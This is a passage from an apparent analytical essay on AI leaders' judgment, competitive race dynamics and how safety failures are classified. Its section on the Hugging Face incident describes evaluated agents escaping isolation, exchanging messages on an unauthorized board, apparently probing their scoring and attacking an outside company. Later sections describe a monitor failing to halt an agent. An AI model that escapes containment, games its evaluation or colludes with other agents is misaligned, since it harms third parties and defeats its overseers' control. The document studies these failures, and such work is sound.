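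The new policy does not prevent a pause, and Amodei did delay training in November 2026. But a pause is a weaker safeguard when it depends on the chief executive's view that month than when he has to justify not pausing. Nobody can yet say that the revision was a misjudgment, and whether or not another company has a catastrophe would not settle the question.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

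Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

That report appeared on August 26, together with reports by METR and by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the reports found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR added that the agents were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored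 them, not to steal the answers.

Containment therefore failed in two ways, since the agents reached each other and an outside company. Monitoring also failed. OpenAI did not discover that it was probably responsible until a week after the attack ended, and by then the victim had already gone public. In Leveson's terms, the people controlling the test lacked feedback about what was happening.

The reports contain more about the agents than about the people who approved the test. METR describes its work as an investigation of the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration", and OpenAI's is a technical report. Engineers need this information to understand and fix a containment failure. But a review of the decision to run the test would start from other evidence, such as who approved it, how likely they thought an escape was, and whether anyone outside the team had tried to defeat the isolation.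 It would also consider whether the test needed so many agents at once. Redwood's expertise in controlling AI systems would help answer the technical questions, but not the question of how much risk OpenAI could impose on another company.

OpenAI probably had some warning before the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes a separate episode in which limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. The company suspended access, then added new tests and monitoring before restoring it to a limited group. This work must have taken some time, so the failures probably began before the attack. They were evidence that an agent could behave in ways its developers hadn't predicted, though they didn't involve the same test.

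Based on the published facts, the attack is closer to a procedural lapse under the compliance test. If the isolation had worked as intended, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. But, as at Sverdlovsk, someone had also decided to do dangerous work where one failure could harm outsiders. The test is useful for classifying the failure that released the danger, but it is little help in judging the decision to create that danger.

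A later failure is harder to describe as a lapse, because by then OpenAI's leaders knew that containment could fail. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, retelling an essay by a former OpenAI employee, says that the company strengthened its safeguards after the attack but that they soon failed again. The monitoring system raised an alarm about an agent in training but didn't shut the model down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. If the leaders resumed similar work without checking that the automatic shutdown worked, they made a strategic misjudgment. Their decision is easier to defend if they had checked the shutdown and it failed anyway.

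### Whether iterative deployment is a culture or a strategy

David Robinson, formerly OpenAI's safety transparency lead, wrote the essay, which *The Atlantic* published in October 2026 as "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He didn't think better rules would be enough, and he wanted people to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

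He mainly objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable.

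"Guarantees" is a reasonable word if the releases continue. If each release has a 2% chance of a serious failure and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 22% over 12 releases and 87% over 100. This is true even if the process works as its designers intended. Under the compliance test, the fault Robinson describes therefore lies in the judgment of whoever chose the process, though he attributes it to the culture.

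OpenAI's leaders did choose it, for reasons that thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* reproduces. OpenAI used to think that artificial general intelligence would arrive in a sudden leap, and that it could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with disproportionate caution, so it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects gradual progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. This is a strategy in the ordinary sense, since it rests on a forecast and replaced an alternative that the company had tried.

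The forecast's weak point is that learning from failures works only if people survive them and the lessons come faster than the damage grows. Otherwise, expected harm rises with each release, even though the company is learning and can show a falling failure rate.

OpenAI drew a different conclusion after the failures of the long-running model. The company wrote that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, and that this had reaffirmed the importance of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who writes online as roon made the argument more boldly, writing that if the company has now learned that it is too dangerous to go much further, it learned this through iterative deployment. This is partly true, but it makes the strategy very hard to criticize, because both successes and failures count as support for it.

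Other parts of the essay do describe a culture, with attitudes that would not disappear if Altman announced a new release policy. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He also thought the humility the work requires doesn't come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. He considered staying to push for change, but the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

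But leaders decide whom to hire and how fast to release models, so even these complaints concern their decisions. Robinson's two remedies also depend on leaders. He wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and he wants new science showing that models will make safe choices when unobserved before anyone builds significantly more capable ones. The second remedy would limit what a company may build, and goodwill among the staff could not set that limit without a decision by the company's leaders.

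In reply to the charge about strategy, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and that the company doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* takes this as a rejection of the suggestion that OpenAI releases powerful models without adequate safeguards. The pauses are evidence in OpenAI's favour. However, pausing after agents have attacked someone is still learning from failures, which is the practice Robinson criticized, and the statement doesn't address his point about outside expertise.

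In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, agreed with Robinson and said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment, a term that in his view ended up "giving license to sloppiness". He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise. But he objects to releasing systems with flaws that developers already know about, because this speeds up releases without speeding up learning.

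His distinction would help an investigator. Releasing a model to learn something that no test could have revealed at least serves the strategy of iterative deployment, but a company that already knew about the flaw and learned nothing by exposing users to it is only using the strategy as an excuse. The GPT-4o update falls somewhere between these cases, since the testers had noticed a problem but nobody had identified it.

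Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". He defined that core as AI's failure to adopt professional safety engineering from other fields. He wrote that practices that worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents, and that every organization had to improve. This is a generous reply from a current employee, but he treats the problem mainly as one of organizational practice. Even if a company hired excellent safety engineers, as Achiam recommends, its leaders could still overrule them on the next release.

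The blogger thezvi also thinks the proposed reforms fall short, for a different reason. He supports Robinson's call for ordinary safety engineering, but he doesn't expect even a very good safety culture of that kind to be enough for systems far more intelligent than people.

Iterative deployment seems to have begun as a strategy and then encouraged a culture. Leaders adopted it because they expected failures to be small and instructive, and employees who worked under it for years had reason to treat failures as a normal part of the job. Classifying it only as culture would direct the remedy at employees' habits and leave the leaders' expectation about failures unexamined. If only the policy changed, employees used to fixing things after launch would probably keep doing so, at least while the launch schedule stayed the same.

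### The five cases compared

Some of the classifications in the last column depend on facts that the companies have not published.

| Decision | Who made it | What they knew | What the company or reviewers called the failure | What the compliance test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, November 2023 | Four directors | Executives' complaints about his honesty, some of them second-hand | A breakdown in trust, and a hurried decision within the board's discretion | Mainly judgment; partly a lapse if a full inquiry was a recognized safeguard |
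| OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI, which gives no names | Good metrics and some testers' unease | "The wrong call", and a problem that the tests missed | Judgment, made worse by a missing test |
| Meta approves its chatbot rules, reported August 2025 | Legal, policy and engineering staff, according to the document | The contents of the rules, if they read them | "Erroneous" examples that contradicted other policies | Unclear, because the rules conflicted; an ethical misjudgment if the approvers read the passages |
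| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Anthropic's leadership | Rivals were advancing, and one company might not achieve the strongest safeguards alone | A policy revision; critics call it a weaker commitment | Very little, because the leaders changed the rule |
| OpenAI runs the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI; the approvers' names are not public | Probably that earlier evaluations had missed some failures | An incident in which supposedly isolated agents escaped | Mainly a lapse in containment; the decision to run the test needs a separate review |

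## Competitive pressure and the choices of companies and governments

Anthropic's leaders cited their competitors when they dropped the company's promise to pause. Writers on AI risk tend to put decisions made for this reason under the "AI race", the category for harm that comes from competition. Leaders haven't misjudged anything if competition leaves them no real alternative, but if they do have alternatives, the category doesn't explain why they responded to the pressure as they did.

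### Whether good values can survive competition

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI companies are "succumbing to evolutionary pressures" rather than choosing the safest path. They draw on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. They argue that AI systems meet these conditions because developers build varied models, base new ones on the most successful old ones and imitate their rivals.

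Hendrycks and his co-authors give OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. They accept that many people at both companies genuinely care about safety, but write that these values "do not stand a chance" against competitive pressure. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, then adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money and keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-focused employees later left to found Anthropic, which eventually became convinced that it had to sell products too.

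Competitive selection can explain which companies grow, but it doesn't show that any leader had only one option. OpenAI's leaders could have kept the company smaller, and the employees who left refused to go along. Selection also takes time to eliminate losers, and the frontier companies are few and young. Their leaders mostly respond to their own forecasts of falling behind, which can be wrong.

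The race category also includes decisions that other writers explain differently. Hendrycks and colleagues place the Ford Pinto in it because Ford developed the car in only 25 months while imports were taking its customers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the same car as an example of indifference. Both descriptions could be accurate, but an account that mentions only the imports leaves out Ford's calculation.

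The 2023 paper contains a good counterexample. In October 1962, American warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact. The submarine's captain and political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, was also aboard and talked the captain out of it. His judgment changed the result under more pressure than most executives will face. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this luck, which is fair because nobody had arranged for Arkhipov to be there.

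Julie Guirado, who heads the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, blames the dangers of AI on "a broken incentive structure" in Persuasion (2026) and says developers behave rationally within it. Her main example is Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for public release and let selected companies use it to fix the flaws. Guirado reasonably objects that Anthropic decided this alone. But the company held back a product it could have released, which suggests that the incentives left it some choice.

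### Two games that look alike

Game theorists distinguish two situations that leaders often describe in the same words. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side does better by racing only if the other races. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

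Suppose two companies must each decide whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing also creates a risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both companies equally, with a 10% chance if one races and 15% if both do. The table shows one company's average result after subtracting the expected loss from the catastrophe.

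| What the companies do | Ignoring catastrophe | If a catastrophe costs 5 | If a catastrophe costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this company races | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.25 | −1 |

At a cost of 5, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets a higher payoff by racing whether its rival holds back (3.5 against 3) or races (1.25 against −0.5). At a cost of 20, they are in a stag hunt, where each does better by matching its rival, whether that means holding back (3 against 2) or racing (−1 against −2).

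The only difference is how bad a catastrophe would be. If the true harm is 20 but both leaders believe it is 5, both will race and get −1 instead of 3. Each has made a strategic misjudgment, despite responding sensibly to the game they thought they were playing. A leader can also make the opposite mistake by trusting a rival who is determined to race. That leader will hold back alone and get −2, the worst result in the column.

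A leader in a stag hunt therefore has to estimate how likely the rival is to race. At a cost of 20, racing is better only if that chance is above 50%, and at a cost of 30, only if it is above 80%. At a cost above 40, a company should hold back even if its rival is certain to race, because joining the race would add more danger than the company could gain.

The leaders' estimate of the damage also depends on whose losses they count. Directors who consider only their shareholders may see a loss of 5 where the public sees 20, since most of the damage would fall on other people. By their own standards they would then be in a real prisoner's dilemma, but it would result from their ethical choice about whose interests matter. An investigator who accepted the explanation "we had to race" would miss that choice.

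*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model of two states deciding whether to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing brings maximum safety but slows a state down. As the states come to see losing control as more harmful, they can move from a race that neither will leave, to a situation where each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and then to one where both pause regardless. In another case, the leading state is frightened enough to pause, but the one behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to catch up.

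In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage and when states are less sure who could win. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it reduces the world to two states with two options each. It also doesn't establish which situation the United States and China are in. The researchers think the room for a pause is limited but growing, because more people now regard loss of control as a serious danger.

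### The case against racing

Even a state that cares only about itself should not race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. By racing they mean speeding up mainly in order to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every cognitive task, before anyone else. They give three reasons:

- **The dangers are larger than supporters of a race admit.** A race leaves less time for safety research and makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including a takeover by AI and a preventive war by a state that fears losing.
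- **The prize may be smaller.** The winner might not be able to dominate anyone, because rivals could steal its model, sabotage it or bomb its data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, no human might remain in control of it.
- **There are alternatives.** States could agree on safety rules and ways to check compliance. They might also deter one another by threatening to sabotage any reckless project, although such threats could lead to war.

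They start with the payoffs in the "ignoring catastrophe" column above. After making these arguments, they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 and lower the value of racing alone to 3 and of a mutual race to 1, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. They add that only the order of the numbers matters. But the two sides disagree about that order. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world would still rank racing alone highest, so the tables clarify the argument but add no evidence for it.

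Supporters of a race have reasonable replies, some of which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out themselves. Safe AGI could cure diseases, and delay could postpone those cures. Researchers may also need more capable systems to learn how to control them, so slowing development could slow safety research too.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for a race undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, other nuclear powers have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Without that advantage, there is much less reason to race. Good security gives rivals more reason to use force, because they can't steal the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

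These arguments are weakest when the rival will race whatever happens. Dung and his co-author decline to say what a state should do if it is certain of this, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. A state's own restraint can make its rival less likely to race.

That effect can reverse a decision. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 20 and a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival will race. Racing looks slightly better, with an average of 0.2 against 0 for holding back. But if holding back publicly would lower the rival's chance of racing to 40%, its average rises to 1. A leader who treats the rival's plans as fixed will overlook this and may help cause the race they feared.

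Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also claimed in 2025 that no race to AGI had started yet. They pointed to low government spending on frontier systems, researchers who moved freely between companies and countries, and developers who published their models. Their claim described governments better than companies, and by late 2026 it no longer fit companies at all.

### Racing for the sake of safety

Some people want to win the AI race because they fear what a careless winner would do. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a 2025 post by Wei Dai, revisits an early plan of this kind, which he had opposed since 2004. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, had hoped to build a "Friendly" AI powerful enough to change the world. MIRI gave up the plan mainly because making such a system safe proved very hard.

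Dai argues that the plan was bad even on the information available around 2013:

- It relied on MIRI's own new and controversial theory of what morality is.
- Some dangers might be "illegible", or hard for anyone to notice and explain. A small team could never be confident enough that it had found them all, so launching the system would have been reckless, and not launching it would have made the plan pointless.
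- Success would have given a small group enormous power.
- Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it.
- The plan predictably encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention.

This is a charge of misjudgment by the strictest standard, because it doesn't depend on how things turned out. Dai concludes more broadly that humans are terrible at strategy compared with their skill at technology, and he asks why so few people whose job was to think about AI's future argued against the plan.

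Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the longest reply, which he described as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He thinks Dai confuses MIRI's plan to build an AI with Yudkowsky's public warnings about AI. Shane Legg, for example, learned about AGI from a talk by Yudkowsky and later co-founded DeepMind, but Byrnes doubts that the company's founders were trying to beat MIRI. He thinks they more likely expected MIRI to fail. Another participant, who had spent years around MIRI's researchers, doubted that building an AI had been MIRI's main plan during that time.

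Byrnes's main objection is that listing the plan's faults can't refute the case for it. As he understood it, that case was that the plan was very bad but "every other possible plan is even worse", so a critic has to compare the plan with an alternative. Byrnes expects somebody to build superintelligence eventually, and thinks a more democratic project would have most of the same faults.

He is right that a plan has to be compared with the alternatives, and the same is true of the hypothetical board that releases its model because it fears a worse rival. But his comparison assumes that somebody will build the system regardless. If Dai is right that the plan brought others into the race, the plan helped make that assumption true. The history doesn't show whether Dai is right, because nobody knows who would have started an AI company without MIRI.

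Dai proposed instead to delay AI and use reproductive technology to produce more exceptionally intelligent people, who might then solve the problem. Byrnes answered that such people already exist and most of them have not worked on safety. He added that executives and presidents don't get their jobs by being the most intelligent candidates, so a few thousand more geniuses would not change who makes the decisions.

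### Company leaders in 2026

The events of September 2026 are a rough test of whether competition dictates what leaders do. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI set its latest internal model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. OpenAI's researchers were euphoric when they thought they had succeeded. Both companies were also preparing to go public, possibly before the end of the year.

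Within days, on September 12, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Altman and Amodei promised to give outside safety evaluators early access to their systems. The four leaders had the same rivals and investors as a week earlier, but they had more evidence of danger, including new reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, and faced more public alarm.

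Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, described AI leaders as well-meaning people "trapped in this race to the bottom". But he also said that they had always planned to slow down once their systems crossed some threshold of capability, and that they now thought that time might have come. If so, they had been judging all along when to slow down, and could have judged it badly.

Companies under similar pressure have also made different choices. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which its main competitors signed. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said "A race starts today" when he launched an AI search engine in February 2023. The search engine's chatbot threatened users within weeks. Competitive pressure alone doesn't easily explain why Nadella seems to have welcomed the race.

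The leaders' words may have changed more than their conduct. In June, three days after confidentially filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it was on a path toward AI that can improve itself, and said the world needed a way to slow or pause development. Less than a week later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that they were aiming for an automated AI researcher but supported an eventual global body that could slow AI down. OpenAI announced its own filing the same day. Some sceptics told the Hindustan Times that both companies had financial reasons to wait before going public, since their computing costs were rising.

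The evidence since then suggests that the leaders' conduct has changed, but later and less than their words did. In November, Amodei announced a training delay, which gives Anthropic's rivals time they can use. The promise of access for evaluators is weaker evidence of change, because a company can give evaluators access without slowing down. OpenAI has also paused work, but largely in response to failures that had already happened.

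The effect of a company's promise to slow down depends on which game it and its rivals are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals have almost no reason to believe the promise, because the company would still do better by racing. In a stag hunt, the promise can give them a reason to hold back as well. *The Manhattan Trap* treats public promises as a relatively weak form of commitment and methods of checking compliance as more reliable. Outside evaluators might eventually do some of that checking.

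An executive who calls for a slowdown but keeps developing AI might be a hypocrite, or might be waiting for others to agree. An investigator could check whether the executive had named conditions for slowing down and, if rivals met them, whether the company then slowed down.

### Whether "organizational risk" covers a head of state

Organizational risk describes some government decisions better than others. If a state built its own advanced AI, and its staff were too rushed or frightened to report problems, the project would resemble NASA before the *Challenger* launch. The category fits poorly when a president decides not to regulate private companies, because the president doesn't run the organizations building the AI, and an administration with expert advisers, full briefings and orderly meetings could still choose a policy that ends in disaster.

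The MIT repository's category of "governance failure" is closer, but it describes governance as failing to keep pace with AI. That suggests slowness, whereas a government that considers limits and rejects them has made a decision.

The Hindustan Times reports that the Trump administration regulates AI lightly because it considers American dominance over China paramount. Officials fear that more powerful AI would help China become the world's main supplier and gain political influence and military strength. On September 13, the day after the four executives called for a slower pace, President Trump told reporters that "we can put up guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were behind the warnings and were describing "things that won't happen". The White House accord later that month was voluntary.

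These reasons combine a forecast about AI, a forecast about China and a judgment about priorities. It isn't clear which dangers Trump meant. If he meant human extinction, many people share his doubts. But the attack on Hugging Face had already involved a loss of control on a smaller scale.

The evidence about China is mixed. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed China pursuing a race to AGI. Alibaba's plan doesn't establish what the Chinese government has decided, and the 2025 finding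 may be out of date.

Even if the fears about China are justified, not all of them are reasons to race toward the most dangerous systems. A country could remain the main supplier of ordinary AI products while limiting those systems. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could restrict the dangerous systems without restricting ordinary products, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other countries could see. They admit this would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. States also dislike inspections that might reveal other military secrets, which is one reason arms control is rare.

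Governments help create the competitive pressure that companies complain about. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which races between companies emerged especially when states gave companies broad autonomy and ignored the risks. Players in a game are not real officials, so the exercises show how a race could develop, not how likely one is. But the reported suspension of Anthropic's models in June suggests that the US government can intervene when it wants to and is choosing to regulate lightly.

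Even with better intelligence about China, a government would still have to judge how bad each possible outcome is. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States refrains, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad will build the system, because 10% is less than 20%.

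Suppose that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and that losing control means extinction. Refraining then carries a 2% risk of extinction and an 18% risk of Chinese dominance. Building the system removes the risk of dominance but raises the risk of extinction by eight percentage points. If only those two outcomes matter, building is worthwhile only if extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as dominance. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, would have refused, since he said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

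Hendrycks and colleagues write that "rational actors" might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. That may be rational for a leader who cares mainly about the nation's survival. But most of the people exposed to the 10% risk would live in other countries and have no vote, and the leader's own citizens might also object. Polling by the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans want nobody to develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A leader who ignored all these people could make an ethical mistake even if their forecasts were perfectly accurate.

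### Misjudgment and abuse of power

Deliberate abuse of power is a different failure. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over both foreign states and the rest of their own country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Democracy would then depend on the "goodwill and competence" of a few people. A president who orders the use of an unsafe system in the sincere belief that a rival is about to dominate the world may lack competence, whereas one who invents the threat to escape elections lacks goodwill.

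One way to tell sincere leaders from dishonest ones is to consider how they would respond if reliable intelligence showed that the rival had stopped. A sincere leader would have a reason to stop too, while a dishonest one would look for another threat. Secrecy is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because sincere leaders in a race also have a reason to hide their work. Stronger evidence would be a leader dismissing inspectors who could have kept the secret, or demanding domestic powers unrelated to the rival.

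The remedies also differ. Better forecasts and more candid advisers can help a president who is mistaken, but they might make a would-be dictator more effective. Courts and legislatures that can refuse an order offer some protection against both, if they learn about the order in time.

Concentrated power is dangerous even when the people who hold it mean well. If MIRI's plan had worked, a few people who wanted to protect humanity would have held power that nobody else had agreed to give them. Dai counted this against the plan, but did not accuse them of wanting to abuse that power.

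## The case for and against a separate category for leaders' judgment

In two short posts in 2018, Wei Dai argued that people who try to make AI safe shouldn't assume that the humans in charge of it are safe, even if those humans have good intentions. He used the term "human safety problems" for the ways people, like AI systems, might act unsafely when they have great power or face unfamiliar situations. This is probably the closest existing category for leaders' judgment, although he was writing about humans in general.

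### Humans as unsafe systems

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai compares human values with machine learning systems. A system that works well on familiar data often fails when conditions change, and attackers can design inputs that fool it. Dai sees no reason to think that human values lack similar weaknesses. An AI might give people so much power so quickly, or such strange choices, that their moral development couldn't keep up, and their values might then give "essentially random answers".

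This could happen even if the AI did what its users asked. It might invent more addictive video games and social media, or, while trying to help, produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. People could also use AIs to change other people's values for their own benefit. Dai thinks attacking people this way is easier than defending them, because an attacker can easily check whether the target has changed his mind, while nobody knows how to teach an AI to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion.

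A board might face a mild version of this problem fairly soon. If directors ask an AI system to help them think through a release, and it gives them the arguments they happen to find most convincing, they could sincerely approve the release while following every procedure.

In his other post of 2018, Dai suggested that AI might also help, either by supporting people's moral reflection or by taking power from "probably unsafe humans" if designers could build it to be safe from the start. The second suggestion doesn't avoid the problem, since one of those humans would have to decide that the AI was safe enough to be given power.

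One reader disagreed with Dai and thought that reflection is the dangerous part, while instinct is the safety check. A person might have a grand theory that requires killing a whole class of people, and a gut feeling that this is wrong. Dai replied that instincts come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined a computer game that accidentally evolves seemingly conscious creatures, and asked whether the reader would trust his gut about when it was acceptable to shut the game down. He later suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other. That seems sensible for the hypothetical board, whose calculation favours releasing a model with a 5% risk of catastrophe. A director who feels it is wrong to impose that risk on millions of strangers has a reason to re-examine the calculation, though not necessarily to reject it.

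### Everyday carelessness and absolute power

In 2019 Richard Ngo, who was new to AI safety at the time, listed six arguments for treating it as a priority. One was the human safety problem, which he credited to Dai and described as the claim that no human is safe enough that giving them absolute power would lead to a good long-term future. He listed misuse as a separate argument, which covered people who use AI to invent weapons, set up a lasting dictatorship or run enormous projects without enough oversight.

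Dai asked where Ngo drew the line, since both arguments seemed to him to follow from humans not being safe agents. If an AI carelessly destroyed the world while pursuing a good goal, researchers would call that a failure of AI safety, so he thought the same mistake by humans should count as a failure of human safety.

Another participant answered that misuse involves people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, while the human safety problem is the possibility that everybody would be careless or malevolent, given enough power and a strange enough situation. Ngo agreed, and imagined a world controlled by a few unusually wise and kind people with an obedient AI. He thought misuse would no longer be a worry there, but the human safety problem would remain.

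Dai agreed that the distinction was real, but he still wanted to use "human safety problems" for both. AI safety includes short-term and long-term problems, and he saw no reason to define human safety more narrowly. He had written mostly about the long term because other people already recognized the short-term problems.

The hypothetical board falls between Ngo's two arguments. Its directors aren't malevolent, they have read all the evidence, and their power is far from absolute. However, deciding whether to risk millions of lives is already a strange situation for people whose experience is in running companies. Dai's broader heading covers the directors, but it also covers a hacker and perhaps a tired engineer who types the wrong sign.

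Ngo also doubted that institutions would solve the problem, because he knew of none that was much safer than an individual over thousands of years. This objection is weaker against a board or court that only has to prevent one bad release next month. He later wrote that he no longer really thought of the human safety problem as an AI safety problem. Dai has kept working on related questions, and Forethought, a research organization, interviewed him on topics including whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical questions or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

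Dai also compiled a list of the main sources of AI risk, which the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo took over in 2020. The human failures on the list include giving safety work too little time or money, failing to coordinate between countries, making philosophical mistakes in the design of AI, and corrupting human values, deliberately or by accident. Company leaders are mostly implicit, as the people who would have provided the time and money. Dai warned that some items overlap or cause others, so a disaster could belong under several of them.

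### Disasters that need little intelligence

Dai worried about what happens to people's values under extraordinary conditions, whereas Kendiukhov (2026) worries about ordinary incompetence. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that an AI much weaker than artificial superintelligence (ASI) could cause a catastrophe if people respond badly enough. He thinks most stories about an AI takeover are about whether a brilliant AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilization, and too few are about what a moderately capable AI could do to our less competent one.

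He supports this with real incidents, starting with the reversed reward at OpenAI. The director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory connected an AI agent to her real email account, and she had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting her messages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, said he had written a memo calling the company's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". By his account, the human resources department told him his concerns were racist and unconstructive, and the company later fired him.

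Kendiukhov then lists disasters that he thinks deserve more study. A ministry might order a laboratory to turn off its safety filters because they hurt the country's industry. A company might reject a technique for controlling its AI because it adds 2% to costs. Officials might play down early warnings, including deaths, and some people might openly help a dangerous AI because they find it exciting or profitable.

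These examples are useful, but "incompetence" is a poor name for some of them. The reversed reward was a slip. The ministry's order could be a competent way to put industry ahead of safety, and more competent officials would only carry it out more effectively.

The misjudgment in the 2% example could be strategic or ethical. Suppose the model costs $1 billion to develop, so the technique costs $20 million, and it would lower the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The technique is then worth buying if the catastrophe would do more than $20 billion of damage. Directors who refuse might have underestimated the danger, which would be a strategic misjudgment, or counted only the damage their own company would have to pay for, which would be an ethical one.

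Kendiukhov writes that there seem to be no scenarios of extremely low competence. That is a little too strong, since *slopworld 2035 the dangers of mediocre ai* describes AI that is less intelligent than humans but still destroys humanity, through a combination of "hype, overconfidence, greed and anti-intellectualism". This list, too, includes both a mistake about facts (overconfidence) and a fault in values (greed).

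Some readers who replied to Kendiukhov explained why the subject is divisive. One thought that much of the disagreement over whether people can control AI comes from different opinions about competence. Optimists argue that a particular method could work, while pessimists may agree but doubt that the organizations involved would use it properly. Another reader noted that hardly anyone takes low competence seriously without also wanting to pause AI development, although one view doesn't require the other. A third thought that weaker AI would be less likely to kill everybody, and that a lesser disaster might destroy the chip factories and laboratories that further AI research depends on.

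### Whether every misjudgment is a missing safeguard

A defender of the organizational risk category could argue that it already covers leaders' flawed judgment, since one can describe any misjudgment as a missing safeguard. A law, for example, could have stopped the ministry.

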